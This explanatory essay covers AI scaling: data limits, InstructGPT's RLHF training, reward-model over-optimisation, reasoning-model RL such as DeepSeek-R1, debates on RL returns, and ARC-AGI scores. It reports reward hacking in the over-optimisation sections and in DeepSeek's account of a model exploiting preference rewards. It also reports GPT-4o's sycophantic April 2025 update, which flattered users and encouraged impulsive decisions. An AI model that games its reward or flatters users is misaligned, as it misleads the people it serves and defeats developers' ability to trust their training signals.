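Some kinds of text are already scarce. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists text in languages other than English, good code, mathematics and medical data. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026) in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. If Chinese makes up the same share of tokens, the indexed web contains fewer than 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering, less than half of what Meta used for Llama 3. People also blamed a shortage of code for GPT-4.5's weak programming.

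A shortage of text limits progress only if it stops developers from turning more compute into better models, and the record of 2026 is strong evidence against that. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of OpenAI's figures, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. The stock of public text cannot have grown by much more than a tenth in that time. OpenAI's post does not mention a shortage of text. Better private or synthetic code may explain part of the fall, however, since the test text is all code.

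Transformer's account of the earlier pause in pretraining showed that chips can run short before text does. In 2023 Amodei gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling. How much a model can learn from a given text also depends on the methods used. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found in small-scale tests that better-chosen public training text saved more compute between 2019 and 2025 than better models did. People learn from far less text than any of these models, so the supply of text limits current methods, not learning in general.

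Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, wrote on 10 November that a long-running Stanford study had found scaling to be reaching limits. OpenAI published its curve twelve days later. Even if the study is right, the shape of the scaling law or the cost of chips could be slowing returns while plenty of text remains.

If the usable web holds 50 to 200 trillion unique tokens, a training run of 10^27 operations at 120 tokens per parameter would need at most three passes over it. By Chai and Xiong's formula, repeated tokens at that ratio keep more than half their value for about eight passes. A run of 10^28 operations would need between two and nine passes, so the supply of text could begin to limit training at that scale. Compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If it keeps growing at that rate from Grok 4, a developer would reach 10^28 in 2027. Developers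 that stay below 10^26 have much longer before text could limit them.

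## InstructGPT: reinforcement learning from human feedback

More text and compute make a base model better at predicting text, but do not make it answer questions. In an example from RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the largest Llama 3.1 base model was given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It supplied "George W. Bush", then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. OpenAI dealt with this problem by training GPT-3 further on people's judgements of its answers, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method.

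### How OpenAI trained it

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT, and the contractors wrote the rest. More than 96% of the data was in English. Training had four stages:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict those answers, much as it had learned to predict web text.
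2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine model-written answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs in which one answer beats another.
3. OpenAI used the pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which should be higher for answers that people prefer.
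4. The model from the first stage answered about 31,000 prompts with no human involved. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third stage, the loss for one pair of answers is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the answer the contractor preferred, y₂ the other answer and r the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the two answers score 1.2 and 0.2, the reward model in effect predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor did prefer the first and 1.31 if not. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so even a good reward model would often be wrong about individual judgements.

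In the fourth stage, PPO adjusts the model to maximise

E[r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E[ln π(z)]

- E is an average, taken over prompts and answers in the first term and over pretraining text in the second.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the model's answer y to prompt x.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model from the first stage would have given it.
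- β sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from that starting model.
- z is a passage of pretraining text, π(z) is the probability the model gives it, and γ sets how much this term counts.

Suppose β is 0.02 and the model has become 1,000 times as likely to give some answer as at the start. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so the penalty lowers the answer's score by 0.14. The last term also trains the model on some of its original text, because the first version of the method lowered GPT-3's results on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. This extra training reduced the declines but did not remove all of them.

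### What people preferred

Contractors preferred answers from InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when OpenAI added a prefix to GPT-3's prompts to make it follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

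Training the largest InstructGPT model with RL took 60 petaflop-days of compute, about 1.6% of the 3,640 that OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, RLHF was a better investment than a hundredfold increase in model size.

The prompts favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written most of them for its earlier versions. But it also won on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and when the judges were a second group of contractors who had produced none of the training data. More importantly, the contractors were judging how well an answer served the request, so a small model that does what it is asked can beat a large one that doesn't, despite knowing far less.

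### Whether RLHF teaches or draws out

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that RLHF "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. It reasons that RLHF used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and so could teach the model little by comparison. Some of InstructGPT's behaviour fits this explanation. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Almost none of the contractors' data was in French, so the model must have learned to write French in pretraining. GPT-3 could also answer a question about a piece of code roughly half the time, but in the published example it listed multiple-choice options instead.

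Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran a more direct test, though for another purpose. They compared RL with best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, without changing the starting model's parameters. For a given reward-model score, the two methods gave answers of similar quality. Much of what RL achieved was therefore possible by selecting among answers the starting model could already produce.

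RL did eventually reach a higher peak quality than best-of-n. The model may have learned something new, or RL may have made it more likely to give good answers that were previously too rare to turn up in a sample. InstructGPT's 71% win rate against a prompted GPT-3 is also ambiguous, since an hour's work on a prompt may not bring out everything a model can do. The 2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small amount of well-chosen training can change a model a lot.

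RLHF did add information about what the contractors wanted, which web text does not contain. They had instructions to reward humility, and the researchers suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged so much. For example, it said that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. On the whole, though, the evidence from 2022 favours the view that RLHF draws out abilities the pretrained model already has. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes the training of reasoning models in the same way, as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". The evidence for reasoning models is different, because their training uses far more RL and answers that a program can check.

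### Over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained against it for too long learns to produce answers that score well without being good. Measuring this with human comparisons was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and treated the gold model's scores as the true quality of the language model's answers.

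The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score. The distance d measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average of the log ratio in InstructGPT's penalty. The constants α and β are fitted, and this β is unrelated to the size of the penalty. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how strongly over-optimisation lowers the score.

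As the reward model grew, β fell smoothly, roughly logarithmically with its parameter count. For RL, α stayed about the same. The table shows the effect on the RL curve, using invented constants with α = 1 in both columns.

| Drift from the starting model, d | Gain with a smaller reward model (β = 0.5) | Gain with a larger reward model (β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.63 |
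| 4.5 | 1.12 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 7.4 | 0 | 1.48 |

A larger reward model lets the developer train for longer and reach a better result before the decline begins. A larger language model made little difference to when the decline began, as the gold scores of models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked after almost the same amount of drift. In these experiments, penalising drift had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the peak, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result might differ in other settings.

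The team chose the curve for best-of-n using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL curve also fits methods that train the language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model.

One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisier than the average, and from 30,000 answers the proxy picked a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55. A person would probably still have chosen the sponge, which illustrates the experiment's main weakness. It measures how far a proxy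 departs from another model, and leaves out the errors people make when they judge answers.

More comparisons help, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gain grew about as fast as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%, and another 500-fold increase raises it by 22%. A curve in ln M fitted nearly as well in some tests, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues also used a model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new language model.

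Developers can do better by collecting comparisons of the model's latest answers during training. By the formula of Gao and colleagues, splitting the same drift into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β × d × ln k to the gain if α and β stay the same in every round. Four rounds would add about 1.9 to the peak of 1.36 in the table. The formula must fail at some point, because it predicts unlimited gains from more rounds.

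### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It released the model anyway, because its automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

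This differs from the experiments of Gao and colleagues, in which the reward stayed the same and the developer optimised it too far. Here OpenAI changed the reward by adding ratings from real people, who sometimes rated agreement above honesty. The trial with users could not reliably catch the mistake, because it also relied on what users liked. A larger reward model would not have solved this, because it would have predicted the same ratings more accurately.

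### RLHF in 2025 and 2026

RLHF is now one of several kinds of training that follow pretraining. OpenAI described its 2025 method as supervised training on good answers, followed by RL with many reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*, The Decoder's summary of his 2025 interview with *Nature*, reports that classic RL works best on tasks with clear right and wrong answers, while RLHF can handle messier problems but does not scale as well.

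Both kinds of RL adjust the model in much the same way. In Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025), Josh McGrath of OpenAI says they differ in the quality of the data and how far developers can trust the reward. Training does not affect whether a maths answer is correct, but a reward model's scores become less reliable as the model changes. Developers still need rewards for work that no program can check. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with the post-training researcher, describes a move in 2026 from verifiable rewards towards "messy user utility".

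For pretraining plus RLHF to reach AGI, the base model would have to acquire all the necessary abilities, and people's preferences would have to be good enough to bring them out. The second condition is less likely to hold. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's contractors to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge, so the reward model had little evidence about expert work. A developer can hire experts, but their time is expensive, and the benefit of additional comparisons shrinks quickly.

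GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, is the closest test of whether a large enough model needs only RLHF. It did worse than o3-mini in mathematics and bug-fixing, which is evidence against the idea at the scale of 2025. A much better base model might need less further training. But OpenAI also trained its 2026 models with RL on checkable answers, so their results cannot show what RLHF alone would have achieved.

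Much of the work in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI cannot be checked automatically. To train models to do it, developers would need either preference data that stays reliable under much heavier training, or skills that models learn on checkable problems and carry over to this work.

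## Reasoning models: reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students, o1 solved 74.4% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-4o solved 9.3%, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The two models have the same pretraining loss, so the gain came from RL and longer reasoning. OpenAI published few details of the training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method much more fully in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

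### How the training works

DeepSeek started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then trained this model with RL alone, without any human-written solutions, and called the result R1-Zero. Each training step had four parts:

1. The training program picked 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic, each with a known answer or a set of tests.
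2. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, with the reasoning first and the final answer at the end.
3. A program gave each solution one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping to the required format. It did not judge the reasoning.
4. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compared the 16 solutions to each question and adjusted the model to make the better ones more likely.

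The direction and size of the adjustment depend on a score for each solution:

score = (reward − average reward for the question) ÷ standard deviation of those rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, and correct solutions earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of getting at least one of 16 solutions right. The method therefore works best on problems that the model can solve some of the time.

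DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million solutions, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to check its earlier steps and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length or checking. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length to about 65,000 tokens. Both the score and solution length then jumped, so part of the improvement came from giving the model room to write more.

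R1-Zero's reinforcement learning built on examples of reasoning already in its pretraining text. DeepSeek says this text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek chose not to use a reward model for these questions, because of the over-optimisation that limits how long developers can run RLHF.

### Whether the gains follow a scaling law

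Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a curve that would predict how far more RL improves a model. Their experiments, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and on mathematics problems, took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They set aside 1,000 problems from the training collection and regularly measured the share of attempts that the model got right. They fitted this curve:

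R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the pass rate after an amount of RL compute C.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited RL compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The table uses A = 61%, the ceiling for the team's best method, and B = 2, close to its value in one set of fits. The other constants, R₀ = 21% and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours, are invented.

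| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 29.0% | |
| 4,000 | 41.0% | 12.0 points |
| 8,000 | 53.0% | 12.0 points |
| 16,000 | 58.6% | 5.6 points |
| 32,000 | 60.4% | 1.7 points |
| 64,000 | 60.8% | 0.5 points |

Near the midpoint of the curve, each doubling of compute brings a similar gain, so a developer who saw only that part might expect the gains to continue. Pretraining levels off much more slowly. By DeepMind's 2022 constants, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the avoidable loss in pretraining, while going from 4,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours on this RL curve removes 98% of the remaining gap to the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law, but it fitted their RL results less reliably.

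However, the two curves describe different kinds of scaling. The pretraining law assumes that developers enlarge the model and its training text together. The RL curve holds the model and the set of problems fixed, and by DeepMind's formula a model of fixed size would also eventually stop improving in pretraining. Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise the ceiling. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and passed the small model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. Longer solutions and larger batches of problems slowed early progress but led to better final results. In one early experiment, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised A from 52% to 61%. A model's measured ceiling may therefore be well below what it could reach with a better training method.

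To test the curve, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The model's later results stayed close to the forecast. For Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. These forecasts are useful, but they extend the data by a factor of only two or three, and a curve is easier to predict once it has begun to flatten. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings that varied by about 2 points either way. The team did not find a law that relates the ceiling to the base model's size or pretraining compute. Developers would need such a law to divide a budget between pretraining and RL.

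A later study, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to such a law, but for small networks trained to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. It gave the agents chess-style ratings, counting the agent that scored higher on the same game levels as the winner. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 rating points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, enough for the better agent to win about 80% of the comparisons. The fitted law was fairly accurate at ten times the compute used to fit it. At a hundred times, the agents in both games fell about 80 points short of the forecast, which may mean that returns were starting to shrink.

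The average game score was much harder to predict than the rating. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, but a rating has no upper limit, so whether a ceiling appears depends partly on the measure. In Craftax, a smaller network temporarily overtook a larger one as compute increased, probably because the agents had stopped fighting enemies and learned to enter a dungeon instead. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law covers every RL environment. Their results provide little direct evidence about language models, since they used a different algorithm and networks without pretraining.

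### Ord's estimate of the returns

In November 2025, Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL had given large gains from a small amount of compute only because developers had started with so little RL. To estimate how well RL scales, he used two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One shows o1's AIME score rising as OpenAI used more compute for RL, and the other shows it rising as the model used more compute on each answer. Each chart covers about a hundredfold increase in compute.

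Increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore brought about half as much improvement per tenfold increase, and Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. The chart's numbers give 3.6 tenfold increases rather than four, or about 4,300 times, so 10,000 is a rounded figure. That figure fits OpenAI's later chart for o1 and o3 better, where 10,000 times the RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

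Ord found similar results in other comparisons. o3 had ten times as much RL compute as o1 and could match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI has not said how much RL it used for GPT-5, so this comparison cannot confirm the rule.

Ord then estimated how much RL would match a new generation of GPT models, for which OpenAI had typically used about 100 times the pretraining compute:

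1. Earlier studies suggest that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference compute, or three tenfold increases.
2. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, so it would need six.
3. Six tenfold increases multiply the compute by 1,000,000.

He finds this plausible because RL gives a model so little information to learn from. In pretraining, the model gets a correction for every token, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. By his estimate, RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

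Early increases in RL compute added little to the total because RL was such a small share of it. Khatri and colleagues estimate that R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. Raising RL tenfold, from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, increases total training compute by only about 9%. But xAI's charts suggest that it used about as much compute on RL as on pretraining for Grok 4. From there, another tenfold increase in RL would multiply total training compute by 5.5. A millionfold increase in RL would take five new data centres for every GPU in xAI's existing one, and five years of the world's electricity.

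### Inference compute as another way to scale

If Ord is right, developers will have to get most further gains from longer reasoning each time somebody uses the model. He had already argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that this was the main source of the early improvement. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which probably had the same base model. When both wrote the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from writing solutions about 30 times as long.

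Developers pay for training once, but they pay for longer reasoning with every answer. Extra compute when answering also does little for a model that has not learned to reason. When OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each AIME problem, GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while o1's rose from 74.4% to 83.3%. With 1,000 attempts and a trained program to choose among them, o1 reached 93%.

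Additional attempts are more useful when a reliable check can identify the correct ones. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points with the usual 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, because it had more chances to write a program that passed the tests.

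### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that adding inference compute is often more efficient than adding RL for tasks the model can already do with enough inference. But it doubts the figure of 10,000, because Ord derived it from a few points on charts without labelled axes. Ord found a version of the o1 charts with the relative amounts of compute marked, which answers part of this objection, but the estimate still relies on only a few points, nearly all from one company.

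Epoch AI also argues that better algorithms can make the curve steeper. The best method in the study by Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. Ord's result is very sensitive to this slope. If the slope doubled, RL would need only as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so a gain that took 10,000 times as much RL compute would take 100 times as much, and one that took 1,000,000 times would take 1,000. But Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI, and all of their curves level off, so a steeper curve could bring a developer to the ceiling sooner without raising it much.

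Epoch AI points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall five to ten times a year. At the faster rate, a task that cost $50,000 at first could cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them.

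Falling prices help people who can wait, but they don't make the newest abilities cheaper on the day they appear. Whether new abilities are becoming more expensive at release is disputed. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked whether the steady growth in the length of tasks that AI can do depends on rising spending. He found moderate evidence that the cost per hour of human work replaced was going up.

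Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion from data on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It compared the cost of using the AI with the cost of paying a person to do the same task. The ratio of AI cost to human cost, measured at each new model's time horizon, had not increased. Even when Redwood limited the AI's spending to 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon still doubled about every three months. Longer tasks take an AI more tokens, just as they take a person more hours, so a rising token count alone does not show that progress is becoming less efficient. This ratio is a better test of Ord's concern about cost than the token count, and it supports Redwood's conclusion, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from RL.

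In *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and thought perhaps two more tenfold increases in RL were still affordable. Epoch's index of capabilities has not slowed since then, though better pretraining may have made up for smaller gains from RL.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

A ceiling on RL would matter less if RL could teach a model abilities that its base model lacks. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it can, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A high pass@256 therefore shows that the model can produce correct solutions to most of the problems, even if it rarely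 does.

The RL-trained models beat their base models at the first attempt. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its RL-trained version in 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised the score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% at the first attempt, while pass@256 fell. RL seemed to greatly raise the probability of solutions the base model could already find, while some rarer ones disappeared.

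Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results, since wrong reasoning sometimes ends in the right number. The team therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems in one mathematics set. Of the 25 problems the base model had solved, 24 had at least one sound solution. Programming tests, which are hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions (distillation) solved more problems than its base model at every k.

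The experiments used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and much less RL than the largest companies use. Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would eventually take a model past its base. Later studies suggest that it sometimes can:

- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested a model with 4 billion parameters on a family of puzzles of which it had solved none in 128 attempts each. After RL in several stages, it solved all 100 test puzzles.
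- *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that models that process images learned spatial skills on problems where the base model had almost no valid solutions, however often it tried. The skills carried over to map-reading tests, though the level of difficulty they could handle did not transfer directly.
- *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that the range of problems a model can solve may shrink early in training and expand if training continues long enough. This would explain why short runs and long runs gave different answers.

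The puzzle result is the hardest to explain as sharpening. A model that fails in all 12,800 attempts on 100 puzzles probably succeeds less than once in 4,000 attempts, so ordinary RL with 16 solutions per question would find few successes. But success on a whole problem can be rare even when the model can do every step. If a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time, it will solve the problem about twice in 100,000 attempts. If RL on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 98%, it will solve the same problem 55% of the time. This counts as a new ability under the pass@k test, although the model has learned no new kind of step.

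This also fits the evidence that *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reviews. Models can learn through RL to combine skills from pretraining, but it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar consensus, in which RL sharpens what the base model can already do and may add new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

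If so, Pachocki's view that RL elicits latent abilities and Kaplan's view that it teaches are more compatible than they sound. RL can produce a model that solves problems its base model practically never would, but the base model's skills determine which problems RL can teach it to solve. Better pretraining would then raise the performance RL can reach, as the larger model did in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

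### Tasks that no program can check

DeepSeek's results for the stages of R1, the model it built after R1-Zero, give some idea of how far the gains spread. DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand example solutions, then applied RL on reasoning problems. It then trained the model further on selected answers and finished with a second round of RL that added rewards from models of people's preferences. The last two rows show AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, benchmarks in which another model judges the answers to general requests.

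| Test | After the example solutions | After reasoning RL | Before the final RL | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Reasoning RL raised the AIME score by 15 points but did little for general requests, and the ArenaHard score fell. The large gains on general requests came in the final stage, which used preference rewards. Those gains may be inflated, because DeepSeek built the reward model from comparisons judged with ArenaHard's prompt format.

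OpenAI's figures for o1 also suggest that the benefit depends on the kind of work. On difficult science questions, o1 outscored GPT-4o by 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and only 8 in biology. Human judges strongly preferred o1-preview, an early version, for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. Even within mathematics, gains do not always carry over to other tests. Khatri and colleagues found that with small batches, scores on problems like the training ones kept rising after scores on other tests had stalled.

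A task also has to be quick to check. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek's earlier model. Faster testing could solve that problem, but there is no equivalent test for writing. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because training on them for longer led the model to exploit them. DeepSeek describes RL on tasks without a reliable reward as an open challenge.

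Developers have responded largely by making more kinds of work checkable. According to Epoch AI, much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into extending RL beyond mathematics and programming, with better and more varied training tasks. This suggests that skills learned in those two fields don't transfer easily to everything else.

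## ARC-AGI: a test designed to resist scaling

To measure general ability, a test needs problems unlike those in a model's training. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published such a test in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Solving its visual puzzles requires very little knowledge, and for five years AI systems made slow progress on them while language models became far larger. Between December 2024 and September 2026, new models came close to full marks on three successive versions, though on the latest they needed software that manages their memory.

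### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise a system's skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His formal definition accounts for the system's initial knowledge (its priors), the amount of experience it had, the range of tasks it can learn, and how much those tasks differ from what it has seen before.

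Suppose a program and a person become equally skilled at a new board game, the program after ten million practice games and the person after fifty. By Chollet's definition, the person is far more intelligent, provided that the two began with similar knowledge. A language model that improves by training on more text gains skill in the same way as the program.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about this definition, raises the objection that the ordinary idea of intelligence is too broad to reduce to learning efficiency, though quick learning is clearly one sign of it. A system could learn quickly and still lack lasting memory or the judgement to choose worthwhile goals.

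### The puzzles

Chollet designed 1,000 puzzles by hand. Each shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The solver has to find the rule that turns the left grid of every pair into the right one, then apply it to a new grid. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reproduces a puzzle with three such pairs.

In a simple invented example, each left grid contains several blue shapes, and the right grid is the same except that the largest shape is red. If the largest shape is also the leftmost in two of the pairs, the solver needs the remaining pair to rule out "recolour the leftmost shape". The new grid might contain more shapes than any of the examples, so copying an earlier answer would fail.

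According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the test's second version, the puzzles assume only basic human intuitions, such as object persistence, counting and symmetry. They require no language or factual knowledge. Every puzzle is unique, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test, keeps some of them secret. *PotARCin* (2026) points out that "skill acquisition" here means inferring a rule within one puzzle, without having to remember it afterwards.

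### Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The best score on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, was at first about 20%. In 2024, the foundation offered $600,000 for a score above 85% (*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, 2026). About 1,430 teams entered, and ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% in six months. Entrants on a separate leaderboard could use the largest language models and a thousand times the compute budget, but made about the same progress.

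In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute per puzzle. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop, puts the preview's cost at roughly $2,000 per puzzle. By November 2026, the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored 98.5%.

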